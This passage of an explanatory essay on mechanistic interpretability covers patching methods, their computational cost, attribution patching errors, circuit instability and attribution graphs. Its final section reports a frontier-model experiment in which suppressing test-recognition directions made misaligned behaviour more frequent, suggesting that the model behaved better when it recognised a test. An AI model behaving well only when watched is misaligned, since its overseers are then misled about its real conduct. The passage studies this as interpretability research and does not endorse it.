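Joshi and colleagues say that activation patching carries out only step 2, because the analyst has no structural causal model for the other two steps. But for a raw activation and a known prompt, the network's own equations are that model. In that case, rerunning the prompt gives the exact answer if the analyst has recorded the logits or the sampling noise.

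This affects the count of overstated claims. The audit's rules mark a gap when researchers ablate a component and call it "necessary". But the paper's formula for necessity on a given input compares the output with and without the ablation, which is what an ablation on that input measures. A researcher can still overstate the result by reporting an average over prompts as if it held for each prompt, or by forgetting that the result depends on the replacement value, but neither mistake comes from a missing causal model.

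Joshi and colleagues have a stronger case when the question is about a concept. For a run of the original coin network in which the coin is 0, an analyst might ask what the output would have been if the network had "represented the coin as 1". Units A and B both match the coin in every recorded run. The answer is 1 if the concept corresponds to unit A and 0 if it corresponds to unit B. The analyst can compute each altered run exactly, but has to decide which one the question is about.

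The choice is harder with a language model. Asking whether it would have refused if it had "seen the request as harmful" assumes an alignment map from harmfulness to activations, and usually nobody has shown that the map is correct. Many different activations could also fit that description, and the model might refuse with some and comply with others. The question has a single answer only if all of them lead to the same result, which is part of what an exact causal abstraction requires.

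### When one working explanation is enough

Some researchers would rather stop asking which explanation is right. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks. It now picks problems that matter for making advanced AI safe and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are smaller tasks that researchers can test today. The team also advises trying simple methods first, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading a model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only when these fail.

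The case for this is strong because high scores based on a network's internals have repeatedly proved easy to achieve. Language models could describe the features of random networks, and flexible alignment maps scored 100% even for random networks. A well-chosen task, such as catching misuse with a monitor, is harder to pass by accident because its outcome doesn't depend on the explanation.

Uniqueness also adds nothing when every explanation in the class gives the same answer to the question at hand. In the coin network, an analyst who plans to set both units to 1 can predict the output without knowing which unit matters. Méloux and colleagues mention an example from physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues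 similarly defended distributed alignment search, arguing that people can still use its explanations to predict and control a network even if an intervention acts through an unusual pathway.

One reader's comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* raises the opposite worry, that a focus on near-term tasks would have ruled out the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance what their theories would be good for. This is a reason to leave some people free to pursue basic research, but it doesn't show how to judge the explanations they produce.

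Joshi and colleagues reply more directly that success on a task has to generalise too. A proxy supports a conclusion about the real goal only if it rules out explanations that would pass the proxy and fail at the goal. An alarm wired to A and an alarm wired to B both pass every test on ordinary runs, but if something breaks the link between B and the coin, only the alarm on A still works. Joshi and colleagues cite real failures of this kind: edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question, steering vectors that push too strongly or too weakly on unfamiliar prompts, and probes built on sparse autoencoder features that fail on new kinds of data.

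The reply is right about the problem, but identifiability isn't the only remedy. A pragmatic researcher can test the alarms on runs where B and the coin differ, and discard the alarm on B without any theory. Identifiability results help suggest which runs to try, but they rest on assumptions that may also fail after deployment. Joshi and colleagues concede that nobody has yet shown their framework predicts failures in advance.

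How much uniqueness matters therefore depends on the claim. To steer a model towards politer answers, a developer needs one direction that works on the prompts users send, and it doesn't matter if ten others would work as well. A developer who claims that a model can't produce a dangerous answer once a certain circuit is removed has to rule out every other route to that answer. In the OR network, for example, a circuit containing only A is perfectly faithful, but removing A leaves the output unchanged.

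## Can these measures be applied to large networks?

A single intervention is feasible in a network of any size because it takes only one more run. Searching for the right place to intervene requires much more computation as networks grow. A developer would have to test every component that might carry another route to the answer, alone and in combination, to rule out all such routes.

### The cost of exact effects

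Méloux and colleagues calculate that measuring the effect of every connection exactly takes about 2 × connections × samples forward passes, where a forward pass is one run of the network on one prompt. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections if the three inputs to each attention head (its queries, keys and values) are counted separately, so 1,000 prompt pairs would require about 65 million passes. Storing and reusing the unaltered runs saves nearly half of these passes.

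The number of connections grows roughly with the square of the number of components, because each component can take input from every earlier one. The table applies the same count to a network with 80 layers of 64 heads, the shape of Chinchilla. DeepMind trained that model in 2022 with 70 billion parameters, which would make it mid-sized today.

| | GPT-2 small | 80 layers of 64 heads |
|---|---|---|
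| Connections | 32,491 | 39.7 million |
| Passes to test each one on 1,000 prompt pairs | 65 million | 79 billion |
| Pairs of connections | 528 million | 787 trillion |
| Passes to test each pair | 1.1 trillion | 1.6 quintillion |

At 20 tokens per prompt, 79 billion passes process 1.6 trillion tokens, more than the 1.4 trillion in Chinchilla's training data. Training takes about three times as much computation per token, so mapping one behaviour would use over a third of the computation of a training run. The analyst has to test connections in pairs to find those with a working backup. If the backups have backups, the analyst has to test triples, and GPT-2 small has 5.7 trillion of them. Looking for rare errors multiplies all these figures again, because rarer errors take more samples to catch.

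The search takes even longer with smaller components, because there are more of them. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations when Chinchilla processes a 1,024-token prompt, one for each neuron at each position.

### Estimating every effect from one gradient

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed as a faster substitute for activation patching, estimates all the effects at once:

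1. Run the network on the clean prompt and save every activation and the output score.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and save every activation again.
3. Run a backward pass from the clean score. This gives the gradient for each activation, which is the rate at which the score changes as that activation changes.
4. For each component, multiply the gradient by the difference between the two saved activations.

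If a is a component's clean activation, a_corr its corrupted one, and g the gradient, then

estimated effect = g · (a_corr − a)

For example, if patching would change a two-number activation by (2, 0.3) and the gradient is (0.5, −1), the estimate is 2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.7. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effects of all components on a prompt pair, so 1,000 pairs take 3,000 passes instead of 65 million.

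Attribution patching gives an exact estimate if the score changes linearly with the activation, but attention often responds nonlinearly. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and the first token's attention score is higher by d. The first token's share is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), which is 0.998 when d is 6. If patching a key reduces d to 0, the share falls to 0.5, a change of −0.498. But the gradient at d = 6 is only 0.0025, so attribution patching predicts a change of −0.015. This estimate is about 34 times too small, and the analyst could easily overlook the component.

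Kramár and colleagues correct this by recalculating the attention shares for each patched query or key and using the gradient only for the computation that follows. Doing this for all the heads takes less computation than two forward passes.

They also found that gradient estimates can miss a component whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. For example, a component with a direct effect of 5 on the score and an indirect effect of −4.8 through a later layer has a total effect of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by just 4%, the estimated total is 0.008, which is 25 times too small. The remedy is to block the gradient through one layer at a time, recompute the scores each time, and average their absolute values. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect leaves an estimate of 5, which is hard to overlook. This requires an extra backward pass for every layer.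 Two of the three worst misses it corrected had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects.

### A limit on what the gradient missed

Analysts can easily remove false positives by patching the highest-scoring components exactly. This check misses components whose effects the gradient underestimates, because their scores are too low for them to be selected. To bound how large such a missed effect could be, Kramár et al. set aside the high-scoring components and patch random subsets of the rest.

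Suppose 10,000 components remain and each run patches a subset containing half of them. The analyst can use the same runs to test all 10,000 components, comparing the runs that patched a given component with the runs that didn't. If no component makes a clear difference, the analyst can calculate a statistical upper limit on the undetected effects.

The limit is less reliable when components depend on one another. If a behaviour needs ten of the remaining components, a random half will almost always include at least one of them and break the behaviour, so the other nine make no visible difference. Smaller subsets reduce this problem but require more runs.

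### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error in attribution patching to the layers after the patched component. Writing δ for the change in activation, they expand the real effect as

effect = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes. Dividing the size of the second term by the size of the first gives a reliability score. If the score is near 0, the simple estimate is probably sound, but if it is near 1, the error may be as large as the estimate.

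For the head with a lead of 6, the second term is −0.044, so the reliability score is 3 and the estimate is clearly suspect. Adding the second term doesn't correct it, since the total is −0.059 and the real change is −0.498. For large changes, Zhang and Wang divide δ into several steps and recompute both terms at each one, which gives −0.488 here with five steps.

Earlier corrections used only the curvature of the component's own activation function. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting for the activation function's curvature alone gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. Their five-step correction reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. The largest model they tested had 9 billion parameters, so nobody knows whether the improvement holds for models a hundred times that size.

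The correction also adds computation. Each step takes one forward and two backward passes, whereas patching one component exactly takes one forward pass. The correction can therefore save computation only if many components share passes.

### Integrated gradients and conductance

Two other methods reduce the error by following the network from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. The analyst blends the two prompts' input vectors in K small steps and computes the gradient at each step. If gₖ is the gradient at step k and aₖ the activation, the two scores are

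integrated gradients = (a_K − a₀) × average of gₖ

conductance = sum of gₖ × (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

EAP-IG, a widely used tool for finding circuits, scores connections with integrated gradients. Wu and colleagues replaced this score with conductance and called the result CEAP. Conductance weights the gradient at each step by how much the activation changed during that step, whereas integrated gradients weights all steps equally, even those where the activation hardly changed.

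Wu's team constructed a case where the difference reverses a ranking. Two activations contribute separately to the output, and the input changes in three equal steps:

| | First activation: change | First activation: gradient | Second activation: change | Second activation: gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | ⅓ | 1 | 1 | ⅓ |
| Step 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ⅓ |
| Step 3 | ⅓ | 1 | 1 | ⅓ |
| Real effect | 0.67 | | 1 | |
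| Integrated gradients | 1.11 | | 1 | |
| Conductance | 0.67 | | 1 | |

The first activation moves most in step 2, when it has no influence on the output. Integrated gradients multiplies this activation's total movement (5/3) by its average gradient (⅔), and so ranks it above the second activation, even though the second matters more.

Wu et al. proved that conductance always ranks contributions correctly when the output is a sum of separate branches. The residual stream is such a sum, but later layers combine its terms nonlinearly, so the proof doesn't cover a whole transformer. In their experiments, which used 200 steps per prompt, circuits found with conductance were no more faithful overall than those found with integrated gradients. This may be partly because testing a circuit freezes everything outside it, which puts the network on a different path from the one used for scoring.

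The circuits found with conductance were more stable, however. The team drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and searched for a circuit with each. Across four models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, the four circuits generally matched one another at least as closely with conductance as with integrated gradients, and often more closely.

### Circuits that change with the sample

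Instability is a serious problem for the approximate methods. Exact effects in GPT-2 small vary across prompts by about half their mean, as described earlier, but Méloux and his co-authors found that the gradient estimates vary by more than their mean. A circuit consists of the connections with the highest average scores, so a different sample of prompts can produce a different circuit.

They ran EAP-IG repeatedly on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. For example, two circuits of 100 connections each that share 72 have an overlap of 0.56. The third column of the table omits subject-verb agreement because they did not paraphrase the prompts for that task.

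| What changed between runs | Average overlap | Overlap without subject-verb agreement | Answers that differ from the full model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resample of the same prompts | 0.561 | 0.43 | 44% |
| New prompts from the same generator | 0.790 | 0.75 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.80 | 15% |

A bootstrap resample draws as many prompts as the original dataset contains, with replacement, so it repeats some and omits about 37%. Oddly, this changed the circuits more than an entirely new set of prompts did. The bootstrap circuits were also much less accurate. For Llama-3.2-1B on the task with Mary and John, they disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from new prompts. The original dataset probably differed from the generated ones in some other way, so 0.561 may overstate the instability due to sampling alone.

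In GPT-2 small, the overlaps clustered around several values, which suggests that the search returns one of a few distinct circuits. On the task with Mary and John, the circuits were less stable in the Llama models, with overlaps of 0.34 to 0.39 under bootstrap resampling, compared with 0.67 in GPT-2 small. This is discouraging for larger models, but comparing three models can't separate the effect of size from the effects of design and training.

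Changing the analyst's settings had even larger effects. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and his colleagues varied how they computed the scores, how they combined them across prompts, and what they used to replace activations. They compared each resulting circuit with the median circuit for its task, and the lowest overlap was 0.086 for choosing a later year and 0.071 for the Mary and John task.

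The problem is smaller than these numbers suggest, because the circuits were tiny. An overlap of 0.071 means that a circuit with nine connections shared one connection with a median circuit of six. The circuits for Mary and John also gave a different answer from the full model at least 69% of the time, so they were poor explanations whatever their overlap. On both tasks, the five settings that patched in corrupted activations gave the same error rate and the same KL divergence to two digits, although their circuits differed, probably because circuits this small hardly influenced the output. The experiment shows that the tool can return almost unrelated circuits without warning, but it is weak evidence that the model has many good circuits.

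Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* that small changes to another setting, the cut-off for including a component, can yield different structures. Méloux and his co-authors recommend that researchers routinely report how much their circuits vary under resampling, and justify their settings. Measuring this variation requires one extra search per resample, which is practical with gradient methods but not with exact ones.

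### Different templates, different circuits

A steadier scoring method doesn't help if the network handles two versions of a task differently. Wu's team searched GPT-2 small for a separate circuit on each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts, which were built from many templates. The circuits fell into two groups, each corresponding to particular templates. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but there was almost no overlap between the groups.

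In one example, the team found a circuit of 712 connections for the prompt "The senators like to watch television shows and" and one of 754 for "The teachers the parent". On the second prompt, the full model's preference for the correct verb form, measured as a difference in probability, was 0.12. This fell to 0.07 with only the second prompt's circuit active, and to −0.22 with only the first prompt's circuit active, which means the model then preferred the wrong form.

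Wu and his co-authors conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in endless ways. They also interpret the separate circuits as redundant algorithms, which goes further than the example supports. In the example, the verb in the first sentence agrees with a noun many words back, while the verb in the second agrees with the noun just before it. Even a well-organised network might need different attention heads to find the two nouns.

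The overlap between templates is sometimes well above zero. On two code-completion tasks, it averaged 0.37 to 0.42 in ordinary models, in circuits that contained about 5% of all connections. Random circuits of that size would overlap by only about 0.03. Other researchers had found that training models with mostly zero weights produces smaller circuits, but this training did not merge the circuits for different templates.

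### Why the two studies disagree about paraphrases

In Méloux et al.'s results, paraphrased prompts produced some of the most similar circuits, with an average overlap of 0.799. Wu et al. nevertheless cite that work for the finding that paraphrasing can change a circuit dramatically.

Méloux's team averaged scores over a whole dataset before choosing a circuit, while Wu's team chose one circuit per prompt, so the two studies measured different things. A circuit chosen from averaged scores can be stable across datasets even if it combines two separate mechanisms. Suppose template A uses connections 1 to 50 and template B uses connections 51 to 100. Single-prompt circuits for the two templates then have an overlap of 0. But if two datasets each contain equal numbers of A and B prompts, averaging can select all 100 connections both times, which gives an overlap of 1.

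The tasks and circuit sizes also differed. Wu's clearest example was subject-verb agreement, which Méloux's team did not paraphrase. The templates for that task change the sentence's grammar as well as its wording. Wu's circuits had hundreds or thousands of connections, while many of Méloux's had fewer than 30.

Both results can be right, and which one matters depends on the claim. An average circuit may adequately describe what a model does over a fixed set of prompts, but predicting how an edit will affect new phrasings requires testing each template separately.

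### Choosing the variables

Even with faster scoring, researchers still have to choose which units to score. Neurons are a poor choice in a large model because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Making a network larger doesn't seem to make its neurons easier to interpret. Cirillo and colleagues describe a study of vision models in which participants had to pick out the images that strongly activated a neuron. Participants did better with the original network than with a scaled-up one.

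Sparse autoencoders replace neurons with learned features, but the analyst has to decide how many features to allow. Cirillo and his co-authors point out that the concept under study is not guaranteed to have a feature of its own. If it doesn't, an analyst who wants to suppress the concept has no feature to target, and testing every available feature will not reveal that one is missing.

### Attribution graphs

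In 2025 Anthropic researchers led by Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey combined learned features with gradient-like scores in a method called circuit tracing. They trained a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts an MLP's output from its input instead of reproducing its input. In their version, the cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The method then works as follows:

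1. Replace the model's MLPs with the transcoder. The result is the replacement model.
2. Run the original model on one prompt and record its attention patterns.
3. Run the replacement model with those patterns held fixed, adding an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's.
4. Draw a graph whose points are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the output.
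5. Label each arrow with the direct effect of one point on another, and remove the weakest arrows.

With attention fixed, the direct effects are linear and easy to calculate. If a feature has an activation of 2 and each unit of activation adds 0.3 to the input of a later feature, the arrow between them has a weight of 0.6. The calculation covers only the features active on one prompt, so researchers don't have to patch millions of connections.

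### How much the graphs capture

The error terms ensure that the graph's output always matches the original model's. Without them, Anthropic's replacement model predicted the same next token as the original about half the time.

The usual scores measure how much the graph relies on error terms. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to the graph's nodes that comes from features or tokens, weighted by each node's influence. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the input to the output through features alone. It is lower than the completeness score because errors enter at every step. If features supply 90% of the input at each step, 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the influence along a chain of five steps passes through features alone.

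| Source | Network | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CLT-Forge* (2026) | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |
| *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), new design | Language model, 100 prompts | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| *Cross-Layer TopK*, earlier design | Language model, 100 prompts | 0.578 | 0.889 |

The computation needed to train a transcoder is manageable for small models. *CLT-Forge* reports that training one for Llama-3.2-1B with 65,536 features per layer took 17 hours on eight H100 processors.

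Agreement on the next token can be much higher than Anthropic's figure. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) used transcoders on models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and the smallest replacement model agreed with the original on 98.7% of tokens. But the prompts came from a narrow set of memory tasks, so the result is weak evidence about general text. Performance also depends on how much of the network is replaced. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), accuracy stayed close to the original when transcoders replaced only late layers, but fell when they replaced every layer for every part of the image.

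Even an attribution graph with high scores omits a good deal. The attention patterns are fixed, so the graph can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended to a particular token. It leaves out features that were inactive on the prompt, including any whose suppression was important. It also describes a single prompt, so it has the same problem as templates. Anthropic's team said that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

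A more basic problem is that the transcoder learns from recorded activations. Suppose one layer of the coin network reads units A and B and outputs the value of A. If A and B are always equal in the recordings, a transcoder can predict the output perfectly by reading B. Its graph would show B causing the output, with no error terms and a score of 1 on both measures. Similarly, the transcoder in the memory study could have reached the same tokens by different steps, despite the 98.7% agreement. The arrows in an attribution graph represent causal effects in the replacement model, so they are only hypotheses about the original network.

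### Checking a graph by intervention

The analyst tests these hypotheses by changing the features' contributions in the original model and running the later layers. Given "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". The graph for this prompt contained a group of features for Texas between those for Dallas and the answer. As in an interchange intervention, the Anthropic team replaced the Texas features with California features from another prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento".

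That result is strong evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step on this prompt. It doesn't show that the graph includes every route, and the model could also associate Dallas directly with Austin. In many of these tests the team also pushed features well beyond their natural range, for instance to a negative multiple of their normal activation, which can produce the expected answer through a route the model doesn't normally use.

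### Causal tests on frontier models

Developers can also intervene on their most capable models without mapping a circuit first. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) describes an experiment to check whether the model behaved well partly because it could tell it was being tested. The researchers found directions in its activations associated with recognising an artificial scenario, then suppressed them during scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct. In some cases, misaligned behaviour became more frequent.

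The result implies that the model's good behaviour in tests can depend on these directions. It doesn't establish that they carry only the recognition of a test, because a large enough disturbance in any direction can change behaviour. The natural control is to suppress random directions by the same amount. If the behaviour hadn't changed, the experiment would have been hard to interpret, since the model might have recognised the test in some other way.

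In another experiment that year, Lindsey inserted the activation pattern for a concept, such as a particular word, into Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. Because the experimenter knows which concept was inserted, the model's report can be checked for accuracy. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time at the layer and strength that worked best, and less often at other settings.

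Each of these experiments tests a few directions chosen in advance, which takes little more computation than generating the text. Outside researchers can run the same kind of test on any model whose weights are public, but they need the developer's cooperation to test closed models.
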